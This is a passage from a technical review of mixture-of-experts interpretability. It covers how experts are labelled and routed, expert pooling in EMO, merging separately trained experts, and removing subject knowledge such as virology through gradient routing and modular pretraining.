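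Each expert's probe also used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If an expert receives mostly LaTeX, its neuron mainly has to distinguish brackets from other LaTeX, whereas a neuron in an ordinary model has to distinguish them from everything else. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter. Filtering can also inflate the score directly. A probe that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the proportion of tokens that have the concept. The researchers balanced their samples before filtering, so $p$ was 0.5 and this F1 would be 0.67. But if 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, always predicting "yes" scores 0.95, and choosing the highest-scoring expert tends to select such cases.

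A fairer comparison would run the test on all tokens and count a neuron as inactive when the router does not select its expert. It would also give both kinds of model the same number of attempts.

### Giving experts names

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts automatically. The router's weight alone does not show how much an expert contributes, since a chosen expert may output a vector close to zero. They therefore ranked passages by the length of the vector that the expert adds to the stream, $g_i \lVert E_i(h) \rVert$. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, the 20 passages with the highest peaks and the words that the expert's output made most likely at those peaks, and it wrote a one-sentence label.

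Some labels are very specific. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues the names of chemicals such as *glutamine*, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. To score each label, a language model judged which of 20 passages fitted it, ten that had activated the expert and ten that had activated other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 experts often scored above 0.9. Answering "yes" for every passage would score 0.67.

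The researchers also tested the labels on new sentences. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they had 20 sentences written from the label alone. Each sentence contained a word that should trigger the expert and, after it, a word that the expert should make more likely. One sentence for an expert on idioms ended with "the elephant in the room", where the second *the* was the trigger and *room* the word to promote. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the later word's score.

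This is a weak test because OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so almost any active expert that helps the target word at all will be in the top eight. The result mainly confirms that the label predicts when the router picks the expert. The control is also weak. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was not picked in 80% of cases, but with 8 of 64 experts active, a randomly chosen expert would be left out 87.5% of the time. The researchers call the evidence causal, but they calculated each expert's contribution without removing the expert to see whether the prediction changed.

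They conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. To support this, they sorted the vocabulary into groups, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. This is weaker evidence for narrow tasks than it appears, because merging groups can only hide differences, so finer groups tend to produce larger ones anyway.

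### Tracing features back to experts

The newest evidence for readable experts avoids labels until the last step. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features for each layer. Before the autoencoder discards weak features, a feature's activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in $y$ plus a constant. Since $y$ is itself a sum over experts, the activation splits exactly:

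$$f = \sum_{i} g_i \; w \cdot E_i(h) + b$$

where $w$ is the feature's direction and $b$ the constant. In the worked example, a feature that reads only the second number of the output gets all of its 2.19 from expert A. A feature that reads only the first gets 0.73 from A and 0.54 from B, or 43% from an expert whose routing weight is 27%.

In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied on average 51% of the positive contributions, while the largest routing weight averaged 23%. Zhuo and colleagues count an expert as dominant for a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the contributions on average over a large body of text. Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, depending on the layer, and at least 85% had one or two. Most pairs of experts dominated almost none of the same features.

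GPT-5.5 then described up to 2,000 features for each expert in layer 30. One expert's descriptions were mainly about Java and Android code, another's about front-end web code, and a third's about geography and weather. Separate experts handled geometry and arithmetic. These specialisms are narrower than "code" or "mathematics", and nobody had to supply the categories.

The numbers show that a feature usually belongs to one or two experts, but an expert may still have more than one job. A million features divided among 128 experts comes to about 8,000 each, enough to cover Java and many other subjects. The researchers report that most experts' descriptions concentrate on a few themes, but that claim, unlike the exact split above, depends on reading the descriptions. The autoencoder may also account for some of the concentration, because it learned its features from sums of expert outputs,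 and a direction that one expert often writes is easy for it to discover.

### What the router responds to

Wang and colleagues start from the fact that the router is a matrix. For any two hidden vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$,

$$\lVert P h_1 - P h_2 \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

where $\lVert P \rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar hidden vectors must therefore get similar scores. The paper proves a tighter version, which considers mainly the directions in which hidden vectors vary most, and finds the expected pattern in five models.

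The reverse does not hold, because very different tokens can share an expert. In the worked example, a token with the hidden vector (4, 3) gives experts A and B scores of 4 and 3. These still differ by 1, so the router picks the same two experts with the same weights as it did for (2, 1). According to Wang and colleagues, this sharing makes experts at least as hard to understand as hidden vectors.

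Load balancing also complicates expert specialisation, because a balancing loss trains the router to ignore what all the tokens in a batch share. Suppose each hidden vector in the batch is the sum of a shared part $\mu$ and a part that differs between tokens. The shared part would push all the tokens towards the same experts, so the loss trains the router to make $P\mu$ nearly the same for every expert. In a small batch that is all about chemistry, "being about chemistry" could be part of $\mu$. The router suppressed the shared direction in deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, which used a balancing loss, but not in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load without one.

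The researchers then took 60 models' written solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both, divided by the number on either. The overlap was about 60% both for different models' solutions to the same problem and for one model's solutions to different problems. It was much higher for two attempts by one model at the same problem.

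The choice of experts therefore depended about as much on who wrote a solution as on which problem it solved. This is evidence against the model having experts for particular mathematical ideas. It is weaker evidence about experts for broader subjects or for tasks such as closing brackets, because every text compared was a solution to a mathematics problem and would use all of those experts.

Expert use also depends on whether the model is reading its input or writing its answer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but its expert use for the two diverged once it began to write. Someone who described those experts from prompts alone would miss most of what distinguishes them.

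Human categories may not be the best way to divide the work. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained a model to compress and redraw sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. With one expert per category, the average error was 16.6. When the router learned its own division, the error was lowest with seven experts, at about 15.7. A single category can contain different drawing problems, such as cat faces and cats with bodies. Mittal and colleagues found that modules assigned by hand usually did best, but they had built their data from known rules. A good division of labour need not follow the designers' categories when those are only a convenient way of describing the data.

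### Overlapping territories

If each expert handled a separate region of the input space, the hidden vectors sent to one expert should lie in different directions from those sent to another. Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested this in six models in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best capture the variation in its inputs. They then divided the average distance between two experts' sets of directions by the distance between one expert's overall set and the sets found in small neighbourhoods of its own inputs. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the experts handle separate regions, but across 18 layers it ranged from 0.78 to 1.06.

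The router's choice still matters. In the median case, a matched set of other experts left 28% more of a token's hidden vector uncovered than the router's set did. The chosen experts suit the token, but they are similar to one another and overlap in much of what they cover.

An expert's inputs are a poor guide to its usefulness. Experts with overlapping inputs are not necessarily redundant, because they can compute different things from similar vectors. Tian and colleagues started with the highest-ranked expert and added the others one at a time. The additional expert improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

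### Eleven clusters instead of one

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) compared two accounts of how experts specialise. In one, an expert covers a single coherent subject, such as medicine. In the other, which they call superposed specialisation, an expert covers a collection of small, unrelated topics, much as a neuron does in superposition.

They give two reasons to expect the second. Topics that rarely occur together, such as bruises and electronic components, can share an expert with little interference, so it is useful to combine them. And when a training batch contains only a few subjects, load balancing forces the router to spread each subject across many experts.

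To test this, they used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick each expert. They had a language model describe every feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered one subject, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features were a random selection, they should fall into about 16.6, since

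$$50 \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, in the deepest layer tested for each.

Experts are clearly more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject. The measure may understate their coherence for two reasons. With 50 clusters, a subject like medicine might well be split into anatomy, diseases and drugs, so a perfectly coherent expert could span 3 or 4 clusters. Each feature could also be assigned to only one expert, so if two experts both handled Java, each Java feature would go to one of them, and the other would have to fill its list with features from other clusters. The measure may also overstate coherence, because the chance figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower that figure and bring the experts closer to chance.

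The descriptions of individual experts support the general picture. One gpt-oss expert responds to words for injuries such as *bruised*, to punctuation in code and formulas, to the ends of brand names and to components such as diodes. Lasy and colleagues also compared 16 sources of text, including program code and scientific papers. A few experts were strongly skewed towards one source, but most received text from each source roughly in proportion to the source's size.

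### How well descriptions predict routing

An expert with many functions can still be interpretable if someone lists all of them. Lasy and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 45 most predictive features for each expert. For each feature, they included passages where it was active and the router picked the expert, and passages where the router did not. Claude combined these into one description of the expert. GPT-5.6 Luna then used the description to judge which of 100 new passages contained tokens sent to that expert, as 15 of them did. The table shows average F1 scores.

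| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label from the strongest outputs, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Combined description of 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The combined descriptions are the best so far, but they are still too inaccurate to rely on. In gpt-oss, the router picked the expert for slightly less than half of the passages that matched its description, and about a third of the passages for which it picked the expert didn't match. Putting the features into words loses some information. In a separate test on single tokens, classifiers that used the features directly reached an F1 of 0.73 in one gpt-oss layer and 0.74 in one OLMoE layer, but only 0.44 in another gpt-oss layer.

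The third row explains much of the apparent dispute over Herbst and colleagues' labels, which scored above 0.8 in their own test. That test had equal numbers of positive and negative passages, and the positive ones were passages to which the expert responded most strongly. Lasy and colleagues used passages from the full range the expert receives, with fewer positives and a stricter judge. The labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

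### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because Wang, Lasy and Tian and their colleagues mostly study what makes the router send tokens to an expert, while Herbst, Zhuo and their colleagues study what the expert outputs. Both sides can be right. For example, an expert that closes brackets might receive LaTeX, Python and footnotes, which look unrelated as inputs but need the same operation. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group tokens by the operation they require, but leave the question open. Their low score for Herbst and colleagues' labels does not settle it, because a label can correctly describe an expert's strongest output without predicting every time the router picks that expert.

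Whether an expert has one job is still disputed, but the arithmetic of load balancing favours Lasy and colleagues. With balanced routing, an OLMoE expert handles about an eighth of all tokens. Closing LaTeX brackets do not make up an eighth of ordinary text, and Iranian districts do not make up 6% of it. Even if those experts get much less than an equal share, most of the tokens they handle must be something else. The labels probably describe what an expert does when it is most active. At other times, it may do other jobs or contribute very little. The label is adequate for inspection if those other outputs are negligible, but misleading if they are numerous and useful.

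Removing experts would decide between these possibilities. Researchers could label one model's experts by both methods, remove one expert at a time and measure how much worse the model's predictions become on a random sample of ordinary text. An expert has one important function if nearly all of the damage is in passages that match its narrow label, and many if the damage is spread over unrelated topics. Since removing any expert does some damage, they should compare each result with the effect of removing other experts that handle a similar number of tokens. Herbst and colleagues recommend checks of this kind before anyone trusts a label.

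*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) ran such a test on image classifiers, removing each expert's contribution and recording the change in accuracy for every class of image. Removing a perfectly specialised expert would lower accuracy on only one class. The average expert came steadily closer to that ideal as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. This test is easier to run on images with fixed classes than on text, where nobody has a complete list of what an expert might affect.

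### Experts designed to be readable

If each expert does fewer jobs when a model has more of them, one way to make experts more specialised is to add many more. Monet, which Jungwoo Park and others introduced in 2024, makes each expert from a pair of parts. With 500 choices for each part, for example, a layer would have 250,000 experts but store only 1,000 parts. Lasy and colleagues report that routing in Monet becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows.

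Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. Their design, MoE-X, aims to make the neurons inside experts interpretable. A mixture of experts is mathematically the same as one very wide feed-forward layer that contains all the experts' neurons, with each neuron's activation multiplied by its expert's routing weight. That weight is zero for experts that the router leaves out, so most of the neurons are switched off. Yang and colleagues argue that wide layers with few active neurons have less need for superposition.

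Standard experts still have many active neurons. To reduce the number, MoE-X uses ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero, and a router that favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons for the current token. The router estimates this number from the average and spread of each expert's weights, because running every expert to count its active neurons would require much more computation than running only the selected ones.

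Yang and colleagues compared the designs on records of chess games, where properties of the board serve as known concepts. The models used the same number of parameters per token. "Coverage" measures how well the best single neuron for each property detects it, and "reconstruction" measures how well the board can be reconstructed from the neurons together.

| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
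|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet predicted the games slightly better than the ordinary transformer but was less readable on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect it was less readable because its experts are built from paired parts, and experts that share a part cannot specialise independently. However, this may not be a fair test of the design, because it scores individual activations inside the layer, while the claim made for Monet is about whole experts.

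MoE-X did best, but the standard mixture already has most of its advantage in coverage over the ordinary transformer. MoE-X improves on the standard mixture mainly in reconstruction, and nearly all of that gain comes from ReLU. Reconstruction was 0.829 with ReLU and a standard router, compared with 0.740 with the new router and no ReLU. The mixtures also had four times as many neurons in total as the ordinary transformer, which gave them more candidates for the best detector of each property, as in Herbst and colleagues' probes. Width alone can raise coverage substantially. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues widened an ordinary chess model to 8,192 neurons per layer and obtained a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table, although the settings may have differed.

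MoE-X predicted ordinary text about as well as a standard mixture-of-experts model. On one collection of web pages, the smaller version had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for the standard mixture and 22.8 for an ordinary transformer. The larger version reached 14.8, compared with 15.4 and 17.2. The mixtures used about 50% more parameters per token than the ordinary transformers, so only the comparison between the two mixtures is close to fair. The results of that comparison were mixed across four test collections.

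To measure readability on text, the researchers had a language model describe 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and then predict from each description which passages would activate the neuron. The smaller MoE-X scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on an ordinary transformer, and the larger one scored better. MoE-X's neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model's computation. When the researchers passed the ordinary model's hidden vectors through the autoencoder, perplexity rose from 22.8 to 31.6, so the autoencoder's features missed something the model used. MoE-X makes individual neurons readable, but each layer has thousands of them, and the test did not examine whether the layer's eight experts have jobs that anyone could name.

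## Keeping, removing and adding groups of experts

Someone who can't say what each expert does may still be able to control a model by choosing which experts run. If everything a model needs for medicine sat in one group of experts, a hospital could load only that group and save memory, and a developer could leave the group out of a public version. Ordinary mixtures of experts are badly suited to this because they send the tokens of a single medical question to experts all over the model. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changed the training so that usable groups form.

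### One pool of experts for each document

The tokens of a document usually concern the same subject, so EMO makes them all choose from the same pool of experts. Nobody has to label the subjects. The router first gives every token a probability for each expert, as usual. The program averages these probabilities over the document, and the $d$ experts with the highest averages become the pool $D$. Each token then uses the $k$ experts in the pool that have the highest probabilities for that token, with weights

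$$\hat{p}_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in D} p_t(j)}$$

where $p_t(i)$ is the router's original probability for expert $i$ at token $t$. Suppose a layer has ten experts, the pool has four places, each token uses two experts and the document has three tokens. (The numbers are invented.)

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
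| Second token | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Third token | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Experts 1 to 4 form the pool. In an ordinary mixture, the third token would use experts 6 and 4. Expert 6 is outside the pool, so the token uses experts 4 and 1, with weights of 0.42 and 0.33. Over many documents, experts that often share a pool learn to handle a subject together.

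The pool size varies randomly between documents, from the eight experts that each token uses to all 127 that the router can choose from. (One more expert is always active.) In a trial, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 did well with 32 experts but scored only 33.6% with all of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When trained with random pool sizes, it scored 38.1%.

Balancing load over a few documents at a time spreads each subject across many experts, which conflicts with limiting each document to one pool of experts. Wang and colleagues therefore counted expert use across the documents on all processors. This way, the experts can be used equally overall while each document uses only its own pool.

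### What is left with a quarter of the experts

The finished model has 14 billion parameters, uses one billion of them for each token and was trained on one trillion tokens. To choose a group for a subject such as physics, the researchers ran sample questions through the model and kept the experts with the highest average probabilities in each layer. One prompt with a few solved examples was enough to find a good group. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

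| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 (6.25%) | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

EMO loses about 1 point when it keeps 25% of its experts and about 3 when it keeps 12.5%. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture and training data lost about 10 and 15 points. That model started at 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a 15-point loss would leave it only about 2.4 points above guessing. EMO's 3-point loss is also more significant than it sounds, because it is about a sixth of the full model's 17.8-point lead over guessing.

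With all experts running, EMO scored slightly higher than the ordinary mixture on MMLU and slightly lower on everything else.

| Full model | EMO | Ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| Nine other multiple-choice tests | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| Five tests with written answers | 57.9 | 59.7 |
| GSM8K | 12.0 | 13.9 |

The paper describes this as matching the ordinary mixture, which is roughly right. But the small losses on four of the five tests look more like a small real decline than noise, and scores on the same four tests were also lower in a shorter training run.

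EMO's groups seem to follow subjects. When the researchers clustered tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's clusters had themes such as health or US politics, while the ordinary mixture-of-experts model's clusters were word types such as prepositions and definite articles. On MMLU's "other" category, which has no subject of its own, small groups did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, as one would expect if the groups follow subjects.

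Applying the pool rule only late in training gives some of the benefit. Wang and colleagues took an ordinary mixture already trained on a trillion tokens and applied the rule only during the last 50 billion. With 32 experts, it scored 38.8% on MMLU, down from 42.3% with all of them. This drop is larger than EMO's but much smaller than that of the ordinary mixture trained without the rule.

### Enough for the task, or needed for it?

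All of these experiments keep a group and discard the rest. They show that the group is sufficient for the task. Whether the group is necessary is a separate matter, and it takes the opposite experiment to find out: discard the group and keep the rest. Suppose a model answers 70% of medical questions correctly and an engineer has found 32 "medical" experts among its 128. (The numbers are again invented.)

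| Where the ability is | Only the 32 run | Only the other 96 run |
|---|---|---|
| In the 32 alone | 68% | 30% |
| In the 32 and again elsewhere | 68% | 65% |

The first column is the same in both cases, so an experiment that only keeps experts can't tell them apart. The difference is irrelevant to a hospital that wants to save memory, but crucial to a developer who wants a model that can't help with bioweapons, because in the second case deleting the group achieves almost nothing. Such duplicates do occur, as in Csordás and colleagues' network, which learned addition twice.

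A group of experts can also be necessary for an ability without being sufficient for it. If an engineer deletes the experts that handle punctuation, medical answers will get worse along with everything else. A deletion test therefore has to measure other abilities too.

EMO's published results concern whether a group of experts is enough to handle a subject on its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off the groups for gambling or adult content in a product for children, but they leave this to future work. I would not assume that it works, because the attention layers and the always-active expert learn from documents on every subject. When the pool happens to be large, a medical text can also train most of the experts. The training does not reward poor medical performance in the other experts.

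### Joining parts that were trained apart

Another way to get a group with a known subject is to train it on that subject alone and add it to a model afterwards. This is difficult because hidden vectors mean different things in different networks, which was also the problem with the swapped speech encoders. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) dealt with it by starting from copies of the same model, Llama 2 7B. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then put the feed-forward blocks of these three copies and of the original into one model as four experts, averaged all the other weights, added a new router, and trained the combined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

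The combined model averaged 47.9% across several kinds of test, compared with 40.7% for the original. It scored 27.4% on mathematics, up from 8.6%, and 34.0% on code, up from 16.8%.

The joint training at the end makes the parts work together, but it also makes an expert's name a less reliable guide to what it does. Without load balancing, the router hardly used the code expert, and in a shorter trial the model scored 19.5% on one coding test, compared with 27.4% with load balancing. With load balancing, however, the router used the code expert more than any other for mathematics as well as for code, so removing it to take away coding ability would probably damage mathematics too. Joint training also requires everyone's data to be in one place, so owners who can't share their data can't use the method.

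Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoid joint training by having each data owner train an expert alongside the same frozen public model. They first trained this public model, which has seven billion parameters. Each owner copies the model's feed-forward blocks, places the copy beside the frozen original as a second expert, and trains only the copy and its row of the router. The attention layers also stay frozen. Because every new expert was trained with the same public model, the new experts can also work together.

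The router is also built piece by piece. Each owner's row starts as the average embedding of some of the owner's documents, a vector summarising their content, and is then trained against the frozen public row. Stacking the rows gives the full router. Because training never compares the owners' experts with each other, only with the public one, the researchers subtract a little from each owner's score so that the router doesn't send tokens to their experts too readily.

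In a test with four experts, the average score was 46.7 when the owners trained their experts with the frozen partner. Without it, the average was 38.8, not far above the public model's 36.9. A mixture trained in the usual way on all the data together reached 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. The final model, with eight experts, averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

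An owner can withdraw by having their expert and its router row deleted. No other weights were trained on the owner's data, so deletion should remove its influence almost completely. A faint trace might remain in the other router rows if the developers used an optional last step, which tunes the router on public texts resembling the owners' data. While the expert is in the model, a little of the data can be recovered. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics data, FlexOlmo reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 0.7% of them. The mathematics expert alone did so for 1.6%, and a public model not trained on the data did so for 0.1%.

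Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing FlexOlmo's news expert. News writing got worse and other tasks hardly changed. This is a real deletion test, but it covers only one expert, and that expert added little. The public model alone scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo, even though a classifier had removed news articles from the public model's training data. Removing an expert from FlexOlmo removes the influence of that expert's data, which is what a newspaper withdrawing its archive wants, but it doesn't necessarily remove the ability, which is what a developer worried about virology needs.

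A group of experts can also be trained further and returned to the model it came from. Wang and colleagues did this with a 32-expert group from EMO. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the group on its own.

### Confining knowledge so that it can be deleted

Gradient routing trains a network so that part of it can be deleted later. For each training text, the gradient is the list of changes to the network's weights that would help it predict that text better. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks parts of the gradient for chosen texts, so that a passage about viruses, for example, mainly changes a set of neurons reserved for that topic. The rest of the network still helps to predict the passage. After training, the engineer deletes the reserved neurons.

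An alternative is to filter the training data by leaving out the texts about viruses, but this depends on finding them all. One experiment tried to remove knowledge of forests and trees from a model trained on children's stories. When every story about forests and trees was labeled, filtering made the knowledge hardest to relearn. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge, but the model did somewhat worse on the other stories.

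The likely reason is what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved neurons encode useful information about trees, they also help with unlabelled tree stories. The model makes fewer errors on those stories, so the other neurons have less to learn from them.

The first test on a larger model gave less clear results. Cloud and colleagues trained a network of 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens, such as *virus* and *genome*, to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on virology texts and by 1.939 on general web text, so the deletion had harmed the model generally. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training on two examples. The loss on virology was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for general text. Perplexity was therefore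 about 20% higher on virology and 3% higher on general text. This suggests that the virology knowledge was partly confined to the deleted neurons, though much of the initial damage was easy to undo.

### How much goes, and how fast it comes back

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the confinement stricter. For a text $x$ labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject, each weight $\theta_i$ changes by

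$$\theta_i \;\leftarrow\; \theta_i - \eta \, m_i \, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ the step size, and $m_i$ is 1 for reserved weights and 0 for all others. (Real optimisers add refinements to the step.) For some of the texts known to be about other things, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them. All remaining texts train the whole network as usual.

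They used this to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block. Losses are hard to interpret, so they converted each loss into the amount of compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. The table shows how much less this is than the compute the ordinary model actually used, so a negative figure means the model did better than the ordinary one.

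| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved weights, deleted | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Deletion removed slightly more biology than either filter did, probably because articles on other subjects contain unlabelled biology. Deletion also caused a small loss of general knowledge and a substantial loss in neighbouring subjects. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the computing saved by filtering went into training on it.

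The relearning test is the most convincing part. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on biology until it matched an ordinary model in the subject. This took 13 million tokens of biology after a standard unlearning method, which alters a finished model to suppress the knowledge. After deletion it took 92 million, the same as for the stricter filter and slightly more than the 85 million for the weaker one. That is equal to two thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data.

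This model was already poor at biology before the deletion, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to keep the full version for trusted users. It performed like an ordinary model with 15% of the compute, because so few weights could learn the subject. On the same measure, a looser variant reached 70% before deletion and 12% after it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on the version that keeps the knowledge. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject beside every feed-forward block. The layer adds up the outputs of the active modules, as a mixture of experts does, but it has no router. During training, the text's label determines which modules are active, and afterwards the developer chooses. The large main block is always active. It also learns from some of the restricted texts (30% in the test below),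 which improves the full model but makes the removal less complete. The table comes from a small model trained on children's stories, with four topics treated as restricted. Each figure is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss.

| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94% | 95% | 77% | 86% |
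| Filtering, one model per version | 96% | 96% | 78% | 87% |
| Add-ons to a filtered model | 84% | 93% | 69% | 77% |
| Unlearning after training | 96% | 93% | 84% | 98% |

GRAM's results are very close to those of filtering in every column, which is what Roland and colleagues set out to show. But 77% is a lot of ability to retain on a removed topic. A story about aliens is mostly ordinary English, which the model also learns from the other stories. Neither deletion nor filtering can remove what the model learns from the rest of the data, so the module is necessary only for the part of the topic that appears nowhere else.

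Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When modules were removed, larger models fell further behind ordinary models in those subjects, while their general ability stayed close. They suggest that a small model spends most of its training on general language, whereas a large one goes on to learn the subject. One training run also replaces five runs on filtered data, one for each subject and one with none of them, and the developer can switch on several modules at once.

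With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM on these subjects. That method trains a model without the subjects, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each one. When half of the labels were missing, GRAM removed the subjects more effectively. Ability in them was 60%, compared with 85% for both filtering and the add-ons, but general ability was 96%, compared with 99% for filtering.

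Roland and colleagues made only a fairly mild attempt to bring the knowledge back, using about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that more tokens would partly succeed even against filtered models. They also measured only how well the models predict text, and did not ask the reduced models to plan a virology experiment. A model can predict virology papers badly and still give useful answers, or the reverse.

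Two related projects work on a finer scale. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) assigns particular neurons to each passage that a model might memorise word for word, so that the memorised text collects there instead of in the shared neurons. *LACUNA* (2026) confines personal details to known weights and then checks whether unlearning methods change those weights. Such methods normally have to rely on a guess about where a fact is stored.

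## How far end-to-end models can be read and edited instead

A person can correct a model's concepts even if the model wasn't built around them. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) added concepts to image classifiers that had been trained only on pictures and labels, then compared the result with concept bottleneck models.

### Correcting a concept in an ordinary network

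The researchers cut a trained network at one of its layers and train a probe to predict the concepts from the hidden vector $z$ at that point. A person then supplies the correct concept values $c'$, and the program looks for a new vector $z'$ that minimises

$$\lambda \, \mathcal{L}\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z')$$

where $q$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ its error, $d$ the distance between the vectors, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement with the person counts. The remaining layers compute the label from $z'$.

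In an invented example, $z$ is (1, 2) and the probe for fluid in the lungs subtracts the second number from the first. The result is −1, which the probe converts into a probability of 27%. A radiologist sees fluid in the x-ray, so the program moves $z$ to (2.5, 0.5), the nearest point where the probe's result is 2, or a probability of 88%. But if the remaining layers add the two numbers, they get 3 both before and after the edit, and the diagnosis stays the same because the network does not use the direction along which the probe reads the concept.

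Something like this may explain why correcting the concepts in an ordinary classifier had no useful effect on real chest x-rays. The same method did improve predictions on photographs of animals. To fix the problem, Laguna and colleagues retrain the layers after the cut to give the right label when given a corrected vector. They keep the layers before the cut frozen, so the probe remains valid.

The table shows how well the models did before any corrections. Each figure is roughly the chance that a model scores an example that belongs to a class higher than one that does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

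| Model | Artificial data | Animals | Chest x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.686 | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| The same, retrained for corrections | 0.695 | 0.996 | 0.808 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.713 | 0.988 | 0.765 |

After corrections, the retrained network did better than the concept bottleneck model on the animals and the x-rays, and about as well on the artificial data, whose labels depended only on the listed concepts. When the researchers left relevant concepts off the list, even the untouched network did better than the bottleneck model. The method also needs few concept labels. On the artificial data, corrections still worked well with 0.5% of the original labelled set.

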